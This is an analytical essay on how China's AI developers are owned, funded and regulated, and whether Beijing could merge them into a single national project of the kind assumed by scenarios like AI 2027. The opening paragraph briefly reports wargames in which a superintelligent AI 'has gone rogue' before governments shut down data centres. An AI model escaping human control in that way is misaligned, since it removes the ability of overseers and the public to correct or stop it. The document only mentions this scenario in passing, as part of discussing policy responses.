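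Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 wargames of its own. He tells 80,000 Hours that in a good many of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to unplug their data centres until they understand what is going on, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. These results are some evidence that people playing national leaders will consider drastic measures once they are frightened enough. They are much weaker evidence that such an agreement could be enforced. If players can unplug a country's data centres by announcing it, the game assumes that leaders can carry out a shutdown, which a real agreement would test.

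### Why authors simplify

Readers can follow only so many characters. AI 2027 already has a large American cast, and a realistic Chinese one would add at least half a dozen developers and as many government bodies. Much of that detail would not reach most people anyway. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that most people will never read AI 2040 and will know it by a few sentences, one of which is that America should make a deal with China. Exercises have a similar limit, since every extra Chinese ministry needs a player and lengthens the negotiations.

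Policymakers in Washington also expect to hear about a race between countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology and defence circles seized on China's national AI plan of 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would leave the country behind Chinese firms. A scenario meant for policymakers has to start from the story they know. Zvi dislikes the race framing but thinks that AI 2040 would have been received badly if it had not acknowledged that the two countries distrust each other. Kokotajlo now has some regrets about the scenario's plan. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "too DC-brained", because it assumed that America could not regulate AI until it had a deal with China.

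Nuclear analogies reinforce the habit of picturing Chinese AI as a programme that the government owns and is the main customer for. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares competition over AI to both the nuclear arms race and the space race, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In those earlier contests, governments paid for the work and were its main customers. Alibaba, by contrast, already sells AI to businesses and would lose money if it stopped.

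Authors also have very little evidence about how the Chinese leadership would decide. Beijing did not even announce that it had made its economic planning ministry the coordinator of AI policy. An author can therefore either invent a dispute between named ministries or write that the General Secretary made up his mind. The second option is more honest about how little the author knows, but it can make such decisions seem easy to carry out.

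Critics of AI 2040 disagree about how much the simplification matters. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to replacing a system of many competing parts with one "that you model as a point mass", which in physics is an object with weight but no size or internal structure. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* makes a related criticism of *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. It expects the proposal to struggle in China because of its unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work.

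Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more willing to grant Beijing command over its industry. He argues that a state's capacity varies by task, and that China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms and allocating land and power, but much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure about military work and limits on the Party's own discretion. He objects that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths. On this view, Beijing could make its companies obey and still fail to convince Washington that they had. Friedman is probably right that Washington would be hard to convince, but "directing firms" includes tasks of differing difficulty, since ordering a company to build a data centre is easier than finding out what every company is doing in its data centres.

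### Would an emergency create the single project?

The best defence of the scenarios is that they describe a China under pressure, and its present industry is a poor guide to what it would do in that situation. A leadership that feared for the country's survival would accept sacrifices it now avoids and would have strong reasons to pool its scarce chips. It has already humbled some of its largest private firms. AI 2040's Plan B has an American president merge OpenAI with its rivals despite the courts and Congress, and if that is conceivable, a similar merger in China is too.

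Kokotajlo adds that governments can reverse themselves quickly. He points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. That is a good example, but the order only told a company to stop, which is much easier than making rivals work together.

The works differ in how much of this defence they supply. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a merger would bring benefits, chiefly pooled compute and better security, but they largely assume the leader's decision to begin one. Aschenbrenner argues at length that Washington would take charge in a crisis but mostly assumes that Beijing would respond in kind. Gwern imagines the national emergency to ask what an American victory would be worth, so he does not need to show how the Party would organise its effort. *Superintelligence Strategy*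 depends on states being able to restrain their own projects, whether or not they have merged them.

Chinese leaders would also have to recognize the emergency. According to Friedman, AI 2040's FAQ suggests that the Party does not yet appreciate the importance of AGI but will once the stakes become plain. He replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a share in an international scheme. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that they would see themselves as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and sets against it China's lead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Officials who consider all these areas may not see an emergency, even if American forecasters think they should.

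If China's leaders became alarmed about AI, they could give the best laboratories priority access to chips, steal more from American companies, or seek a deal, all without merging the country's developers. The AI Futures Project has written two scenarios in which they become alarmed. In AI 2027 they merge the developers, while in AI 2040 they accept inspectors and keep the developers separate. The choice depends partly on what Washington offers, so alarm is much less certain to lead to a merger than the usual talk of China "waking up" implies.

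AI 2027 allows about a year for its merger, whereas Gwern's emergency starts only after the United States has AGI. Chinese leaders who waited that long might also have too little time to merge anything, and would then have to race or bargain using the companies they already had.

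## Who owns and pays for China's leading AI developers?

In 2026 those companies raised money very quickly. DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong. State-backed investors bought stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese developers. That could be an early step towards the nationalized project in the scenarios, so it matters how large those stakes are and what rights came with them.

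| Developer | Founder or controlling owner | Main source of money | State shareholders | Stock market | Leading model or family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 67% | His hedge fund until 2026, then Liang himself and outside investors | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom and others | Preparing to list in Shanghai | V4 (April 2026), V4.1 Flash (September 2026) |
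| Alibaba | No controlling owner; a group of senior managers nominates most directors | Online shopping and cloud services | None among its largest holders | New York and Hong Kong | Qwen3.8 (July 2026) |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok | 1% of a Beijing subsidiary | Unlisted | Doubao |
| Tencent | Pony Ma (founder); the Dutch investor Prosus is the largest shareholder | Games, advertising and payments | None among its largest holders | Hong Kong | Hunyuan |
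| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan | National AI fund and a social security fund vehicle | Preparing to list in Hong Kong | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| Zhipu | Founders from Tsinghua University | Investors, then the stock market | Funds backed by Beijing and Hangzhou, among others | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | GLM |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Investors, then the stock market | None among its largest holders | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | M series |
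| Xiaomi | Lei Jun | Phones, appliances and cars | None among its largest holders | Hong Kong | MiMo |

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax sell little besides AI and depend on investors. DeepSeek used to get its money from a hedge fund and now depends on investors too, though on unusually good terms.

### DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund

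Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. He founded DeepSeek in 2023, and for three years it relied on High-Flyer for funding and turned outside investors away. In 2026 it decided to accept outside investment to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026).

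The first fundraising round closed in June and brought in about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site, lists the main contributions. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the central government set up in early 2025, contributed about 980 million, or less than 2% of the total.

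Most of the outside investors bought into DeepSeek through a limited partnership. Its general partner, a company that Liang controls, makes the decisions, while the other members supply money and receive a share of the gains. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that these investors have no votes and must hold their stakes for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

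DeepSeek never announced this round, so the best evidence comes from other companies. In July a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan. 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a self-published survey of state funds, puts the national AI fund's stake at 0.28%. The survey would be weak evidence alone, but 980 million yuan for 0.28% implies a value of 350 billion yuan, almost the same as the value implied by Korrun's filing.

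A second, larger round followed within months. In November China's company register listed a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, as the owner of 17.265% of DeepSeek. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, examined the partnership's 31 outside members. Tencent and CATL have the largest stakes in the partnership, at 9.57% each. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator, and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities have 7.65% each, and another state operator, China Telecom, has 2.87%. The register does not give the price, but press reports put the sum at about 105.5 billion yuan and DeepSeek's value afterwards at 615.5 billion. At that valuation, the sum would buy about 17.1% of DeepSeek, close enough to the registered share to make the reported figures believable.

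### What the state obtained in DeepSeek

State capital supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round according to the reports that 刘 cites, and more than a fifth according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The state investors in that round together own about 3.5% to 4.7% of DeepSeek. They hold this stake through Liang's partnership and, like the partnership's other investors, have no vote.

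世界新聞網 reports that a few state investors stayed out because they would not enter the partnership, and that DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate and gave investors limited information. If the state were taking over DeepSeek, the company probably could not have offered state investors such terms and let them walk away.

The national AI fund has votes, but very few. Unless it bought more shares in the second round, the new capital diluted its stake from 0.28% to about 0.23%. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the fund had earlier planned a much bigger investment and at one point meant to lead the round. The report does not explain why the fund invested so much less. Liang may have resisted, or the fund may have been outbid, since private investors were eager to invest. None of these reports mentions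 a board seat or a veto. But direct shareholders in a Chinese limited company can ask to see its accounts, so the stake may be more useful to the government for information than for votes.

IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* gives an estimate of 67.42% for Liang's direct and indirect stake after both rounds. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the largest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. Liang's estimated stake just clears that threshold, and he also controls how the partnerships vote. Legally, nobody could merge DeepSeek into a national project without his consent, though the party-state has other ways to obtain it.

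Liang's control also lets him choose DeepSeek's research goals. Some investors have pushed the company to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint, but Liang has promised to keep pursuing AGI and publishing the results. Investors who can neither vote nor sell for five years have little means of changing his mind. DeepSeek is therefore pursuing AGI largely because Liang wants it to, and its state shareholders cannot use their shares to redirect it.

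Reports that DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai look sound. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a share sale on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. 郑 writes that a person familiar with the matter has since confirmed this to a Chinese newspaper. DeepSeek has also appointed a chief financial officer from the investment industry, and 刘 reports that it plans to apply by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

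The timetable for DeepSeek's listing is much less certain. In late November The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* cited a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause share listings. AI shares were also falling worldwide. Such a pause affects every company waiting to list, and nothing suggests the regulator aimed it at DeepSeek. Still, it gives the government more influence over DeepSeek's finances than a 0.28% stake does. As a private company, DeepSeek publishes almost nothing about its finances, but a listing would force it to disclose its accounts and main shareholders.

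### Alibaba pays from its own revenue

Alibaba makes most of its money from online shopping and cloud services (renting out computers and software), so it doesn't need to persuade new investors each time it wants more chips. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. By comparison, DeepSeek's two record funding rounds raised about 157 billion yuan in total.

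No single shareholder controls Alibaba. Investment funds around the world own its shares, which trade in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the directors, so even an investor who bought a large stake would not control the board. China's sovereign wealth fund bought a minority stake in 2012, two years before the New York listing, but Alibaba's managers continued to run the company. Beijing used regulators rather than a shareholding to crack down on the company after 2020.

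Alibaba has commercial reasons to develop its Qwen models. It publishes the weights of many of them for free, which helps attract customers to its cloud business, since those who build products on Qwen can rent Alibaba's computers to run them. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, also told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's foremost goal. Listed companies can therefore have AGI ambitions of their own, beyond next year's sales.

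A government that wanted to pool the country's compute would have more trouble with Alibaba than with DeepSeek. DeepSeek exists to develop models, so an order to work on a national project would mostly change what its researchers train. Alibaba's data centres also host computing for shops, banks and other companies' software. Taking those computers would interrupt the businesses that pay for them, and foreign shareholders would see the damage in the share price the same day. AI 2027 allows for this by leaving some compute outside the merger it describes.

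Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi also fund AI from their existing businesses, though they differ in how much they want to own a laboratory outright. Tencent develops the Hunyuan models and has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek. Alibaba told shareholders it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024. Later funding rounds will have reduced that share considerably, but it was far larger than any stake the state is known to hold in DeepSeek or Moonshot. The big platform companies have done more than the government to link China's laboratories through ownership.

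### The state's stakes in Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot is three years old. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, taught at Tsinghua University and worked at Meta and Google. The company's value rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion by late July 2026, according to Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Kimi K3, a model Moonshot had presented two weeks earlier, excited investors. They put in $3.5 billion, more than the $1–2 billion the company had wanted, and the national AI fund co-led the round.

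Neither the fund nor Moonshot has published the size of the fund's stake or any rights attached to it. The whole round bought 10% of Moonshot, so the fund received less than that, and probably much less, since it was one of several investors. The company register had already listed other state money earlier in July, when 鞭牛士Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported that a vehicle of the national social security fund was among the new shareholders. A pension investor may simply want a good return. Reports that the state has "entered" Moonshot are right, but they don't show that it controls the company.

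Moonshot has since closed its final private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to sell shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America are working on the sale. If Beijing meant to turn Moonshot into a secret national laboratory, it would be very strange for American banks to be involved.

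Zhipu has closer ties to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and several local governments have helped to pay for it. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024 from investors including Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed body in Beijing. It also reports that Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan three months later from a group including a fund of Hangzhou's city investment company. Zhipu is based in Beijing, but it promised to use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou.

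### How state money reaches the firms

Hangzhou's investment in Zhipu is typical of a government guidance fund, a state-sponsored fund meant to draw private money into favoured industries. A government puts in the first money and invites banks, state companies and private investors to add more. Managers then buy minority stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit once the companies go public. Local funds have often asked for something in return, such as a new office, jobs or spending in the district. This practice became so wasteful that in January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up guidance funds for the purpose of luring businesses from elsewhere.

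Cities still invest in the same companies. Infinigence AI, which provides computing services to Zhipu, Moonshot and other developers, raised 2.3 billion yuan in October 2026. State investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Xiamen and Shanghai's Xuhui district took part. etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】無問芯穹完成23億元C輪融資，創內地AI原生基建賽道新高* (2026) also lists Tencent, Baidu, Lenovo and the venture firm Sequoia China among the company's investors. Each city presumably wants some of Infinigence's future business, and none can direct the company alone.

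At the national level, the government usually invests through several funds with different owners and purposes. 新浪网 compares three of them.

| Fund | Who set it up | Size | What it had bought by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Finance, in 2017 | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
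| China Mobile's industry fund | China Mobile, in 2022 | 26 billion yuan | 58 companies, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology and robotics |
| National AI fund | MIIT and the Ministry of Finance, in January 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | About 16 investments, all in AI |

The national AI fund gets nearly all its money, 60 billion yuan, from the third national chip fund. The chip fund dates from 2024 and has 344 billion yuan of registered capital, mostly from the Ministry of Finance, state banks and other state investors. The AI fund buys small stakes in developers. It holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, 0.80% of the older speech and language company iFlytek, and about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou.

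The AI fund has been slow to spend. After 21 months, Sina could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of spending, less than a tenth of the fund's 60 billion yuan capital. The real figure could be much higher, because Sina's total leaves out deals with undisclosed prices, and an official told reporters in October that the fund had backed a number of good projects without naming them. But even the full 60 billion is less than half of what Alibaba planned to spend in an average year. Spread evenly over the fund's 13-year life, it comes to about 4.6 billion yuan a year.

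This comparison is inexact because Alibaba's figure covers buildings, chips and ordinary cloud computing, while the AI fund buys shares. It also understates the state's importance by leaving out its heavy spending on the industries that AI developers depend on, above all chipmaking. The third chip fund alone is nearly as large as Alibaba's three-year plan, so state money matters much more to chipmakers than to the companies that train models.

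Central direction is also limited because China Mobile's fund invests mainly in companies that are useful to China Mobile. One of them, a quantum computing firm, already supplied the operator's cloud business and became a partner in the operator's research after the deal. All three national funds have invested in the same robot maker, Galbot. This looks more like three investors separately backing a popular company than a joint decision, though they may have coordinated.

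Local governments also help with running costs. Compute vouchers pay part of a firm's bill for renting computing power from an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025, along with smaller sums for the use of models and training data. The 600 million yuan could keep a start-up running for a year, but it is about 0.5% of what Alibaba plans to spend in an average year. Firms that receive vouchers choose their own projects.

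When ministries do choose projects, they often hold a contest. In July 2026 seven ministries invited applications for 24 tasks in fields such as AI, humanoid robots and computing power. 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*, reports that the ministries would put technical ability and commercial promise ahead of a firm's size or number of patents. A government can steer research quite effectively this way and may get better ideas than by giving orders, but it needs several firms that want to win.

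### How hard do the developers compete?

China's leading AI developers compete hard on price. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% and then made the cut permanent. The Decoder calculates that the model's output costs about a thirty-fifth as much as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The cut also affects DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* describes a popular chart with a "DeepSeek death zone", where developers will struggle to survive because their models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's.

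By late November Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and MiniMax's had dropped below their IPO price. DeepSeek was not the only cause, since investors were selling AI shares almost everywhere. Zhipu's state shareholders lost money too, at about the same time as other state investors were putting billions into DeepSeek. A government running one national project would have no reason to let one part of it undercut another, though cheap models do suit the "AI+" plan.

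Alibaba owns part of Moonshot but also competes with it. Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on 16 July 2026. Within days, Alibaba released Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion, possibly to draw attention away from Moonshot's launch.

The firms also compete for staff. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to work on MiMo. DeepSeek took outside money partly to improve employee benefits, which suggests it was worried about losing staff. Researchers also leave to found companies, sometimes with a rival's help. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reports that DeepSeek agreed to lead the first investment in Winverse AI, a robotics company founded by a former chief scientist of one of Tencent's research teams. By then, Tencent had become one of DeepSeek's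 largest outside investors.

### What open weights share, and what they leave out

China's leading AI developers already share many of their methods publicly, whereas in AI 2027 China has to merge the developers before they will share. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3效應發酵！月之暗面完成35億美元融資 估值升至350億美元* reports that when Moonshot released K3's weights in late July, it also published a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. Engineers at Alibaba or Zhipu could download all of it the same day.

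Rivals use such releases. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate hundreds of thousands of worked answers, trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on them and published the results. Later that year Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design close to DeepSeek V3's. The firms didn't need a contract or an order from a ministry in either case. A good idea can now spread from one Chinese laboratory to another in months, and it reaches American laboratories just as quickly.

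Developers still leave many secrets out of what they publish, such as how they choose their data. They tend to describe the training run that worked and say little about earlier failures, which may have used more compute. They can also hold back their newest methods until the next model is ready. A forced merger would therefore still bring some benefit by pooling staff and these secrets, but much less than if the developers published nothing. AI 2027 treats combining chips as the main advantage of a merger, and openness does not achieve this.

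Moonshot gives away K3's weights, but most customers will still pay somebody to run the model. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, more than twice the memory of a standard server with eight H100 chips. Many customers pay Moonshot, whose annualized sales rose from $300 million in June to about $1 billion by early October, with $2 billion expected by December. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, notes that open-weight AI still loses money, and other companies can sell access to K3 without having paid to train it. Moonshot is relying on investors to cover the shortfall until its sales grow enough. If they lose patience, it might stop publishing its best models for commercial reasons, without any instruction from Beijing.

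### The state's own laboratories

China also has laboratories that governments founded and largely pay for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city's backing. It trains the Intern family of models, publishes their weights and runs OpenCompass, a set of tests that other developers use to compare their models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence dates from 2018. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs large computers and has trained language models with Huawei.

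State laboratories were once much closer to the frontier of AI. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented WuDao 2.0, then one of the largest models in the world, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and one of Zhipu's founders, led the work, and Yang Zhilin contributed to it before he founded Moonshot. Since then the most capable Chinese models have come from companies, which could raise more money, pay better and learn from millions of users. People and ideas have thus moved from state institutes to competing firms, the opposite of what happens in AI 2027.

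The state laboratories still do work that companies tend to neglect, including public tests, shared datasets and AI for the sciences, and they train researchers whom the companies later hire. They would also be the obvious place to start if the Chinese government wanted its own AGI project, since the state already appoints their directors and pays their staff. But the government would have to persuade the best researchers to come back from companies that can offer them shares.

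## How does the Party-state direct and restrain private AI firms?

AI researchers can turn down a job at a state laboratory, but the government also has many ways to intervene in the private firms that employ them. It tests chatbots before release, holds small stakes with special rights in some firms, blocks sales to foreigners and decides whether some engineers may travel abroad. Most of these powers concern what a firm's models say or what the firm sells. A limit on AI would require control over what firms train, and China has far fewer rules for that.

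### What models may say

Developers deal with the state most often when they register a model. The CAC, the internet regulator, created a registry in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app. It extended the system to chatbots in 2023 through its Interim Measures on generative AI. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a firm must submit a security assessment, and officials run their own tests. The supporting technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Firms must also sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

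Baidu had to keep Ernie Bot invitation-only for months in 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, after the CAC cleared a first group of chatbots. Registration has since become much more routine. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

Firms also helped soften the rules. The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars published objections, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. It was still burdensome, but firms could comply with it.

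Party committees work inside the firms. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. Managers of state-owned companies must bring major decisions to the committee first, but a private firm's committee has no such right. It recruits members, holds study sessions, passes on the leadership's priorities and lets the Party see what managers are doing.

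In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen Party work in the company and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a Party committee, but it evidently had not prevented the problems with the app, and it took the regulator's order to change the company's behaviour.

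Golden shares give the state a formal vote. In April 2021 a company part-owned by the CAC's investment fund bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance that holds licences for the video app Douyin. The stake let the company appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose a CAC official. In January 2023 another of the fund's vehicles took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a media subsidiary of Alibaba. The social network Weibo, which has a similar shareholder, has told American investors that this shareholder can veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising, which an ordinary owner of 1% could not do.

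Little is known about how the directors use their seats. But the state chose subsidiaries that publish news and video, which suggests it wanted a say over content. A veto at a subsidiary does not extend to the parent company's research budget. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, learned at a Shanghai AI conference in July that firms with plans abroad often resist offers of state equity because it can count against them in foreign markets.

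### The campaign against the internet platforms

The party-state showed its power over private owners most clearly in its crackdown on internet companies. On 24 October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators stopped Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in the world. Over the next two years the crackdown extended to much of the industry.

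The government had many laws it could use against private firms. The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, and made it stop forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. The CAC used security and data law against the ride-hailing firm Didi. It had app stores remove Didi's app within days of the company's New York listing and fined Didi about 8 billion yuan a year later. Didi left the New York exchange and could not sign up new users for a year and a half. In July 2021 the government also banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of the private tutoring industry.

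Alibaba's New York shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. The campaign was one cause, along with China's lockdowns, its property crisis, and American regulators' threats to delist Chinese companies. The companies that nobody founded or funded because of the campaign are much harder to count. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), acknowledges that such sharp swings in regulation can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

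The government eased the campaign when the economy weakened. According to the Carnegie Endowment, growth of 8.4% in 2021 had made the economy seem able to withstand the campaign. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In January 2023 a senior financial official said the clean-up of the platforms' finance businesses was basically complete, and Didi began to accept new users again. Regulators closed Ant's case that July with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. In February 2025 Xi met private business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

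Officials kept their legal powers after the retreat, and the firms stayed with their owners. Officials had stopped a listing, removed an app and changed how Alibaba treated merchants, but they did not take over the company's laboratories or choose its research projects.

They have since used data oversight on AI developers. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Gizmodo report from September that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. China's Data Security Law allows the state to review any data handling that might affect national security, which gives the CAC ample grounds to ask. Such an investigation starts with users' data but can extend quite far into how a laboratory works.

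### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing and writing reports for its user. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy the start-up for about $2 billion.

Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus closed early in 2026, while several Chinese regulators were still examining it. In March the authorities stopped two of the startup's founders from leaving China, and in April the NDRC used China's security review system for foreign investment to order the parties to cancel the deal. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes a person briefed on the decision who saw the order mainly as a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo.

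Meta complied with China's order to undo its takeover of Manus. By June it had cut operational and data-sharing ties with the company (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, as part of its return to independence, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the takeover (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*). Beijing still had power over Manus after its move to Singapore, probably in part because two founders were in China.

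The order still came months after the sale. By then Meta had built some of the technology into its own products, and engineers would retain what they had learned despite the order. The delay would have mattered more if the sale had included a model's weights, because a buyer could keep a copy of them even after returning the company.

Officials have also tried to stop unwanted deals in advance. Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* cites reports from shortly before the Manus order that officials were telling ByteDance, Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, not to accept American investment without approval. In 2025, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly already screening investors before they could meet the company's managers.

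### Keeping models and researchers at home

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to transfer a large model's weights or other core technology abroad if the model took at least 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

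The licensing requirement was only a proposal, open for comment for a month, but a duty to register such exports in advance took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list and suggests that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week to release models openly and license them overseas.

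The draft would still let foreigners use a controlled model through a website or app. It would also exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that releases of open-source technology could qualify for automatic licences. But if the ministry refused a licence, it could end a firm's practice of publishing its best models, even if the state owned no stake in the firm.

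The government reportedly restricts foreign travel by some people who work at private AI firms. In 2025 some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. By May 2026 officials were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives needed permission too. These reports all rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the restrictions affect.

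State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). Researchers who have not broken these rules would be subject to an older law, which covers anyone whose departure might endanger national security, or to informal instructions given to their employers.

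These limits keep knowledge in China but do not determine what researchers work on. They may also lead ambitious engineers to emigrate early, before they become important enough to need permission. Zhejiang officials went further and told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff. This protects DeepSeek and disadvantages its rivals, a small departure from the open competition for researchers elsewhere in the industry.

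### The government as a customer

The government can also steer developers by buying from them. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 supports state purchases of computing services as part of "AI+". In early 2025 state companies and local governments hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Much of this demand came from local officials who wanted to impress Beijing, rather than from a central order directing research. A buyer can demand security features or Chinese chips, but it cannot compel a firm that doesn't need the contract.

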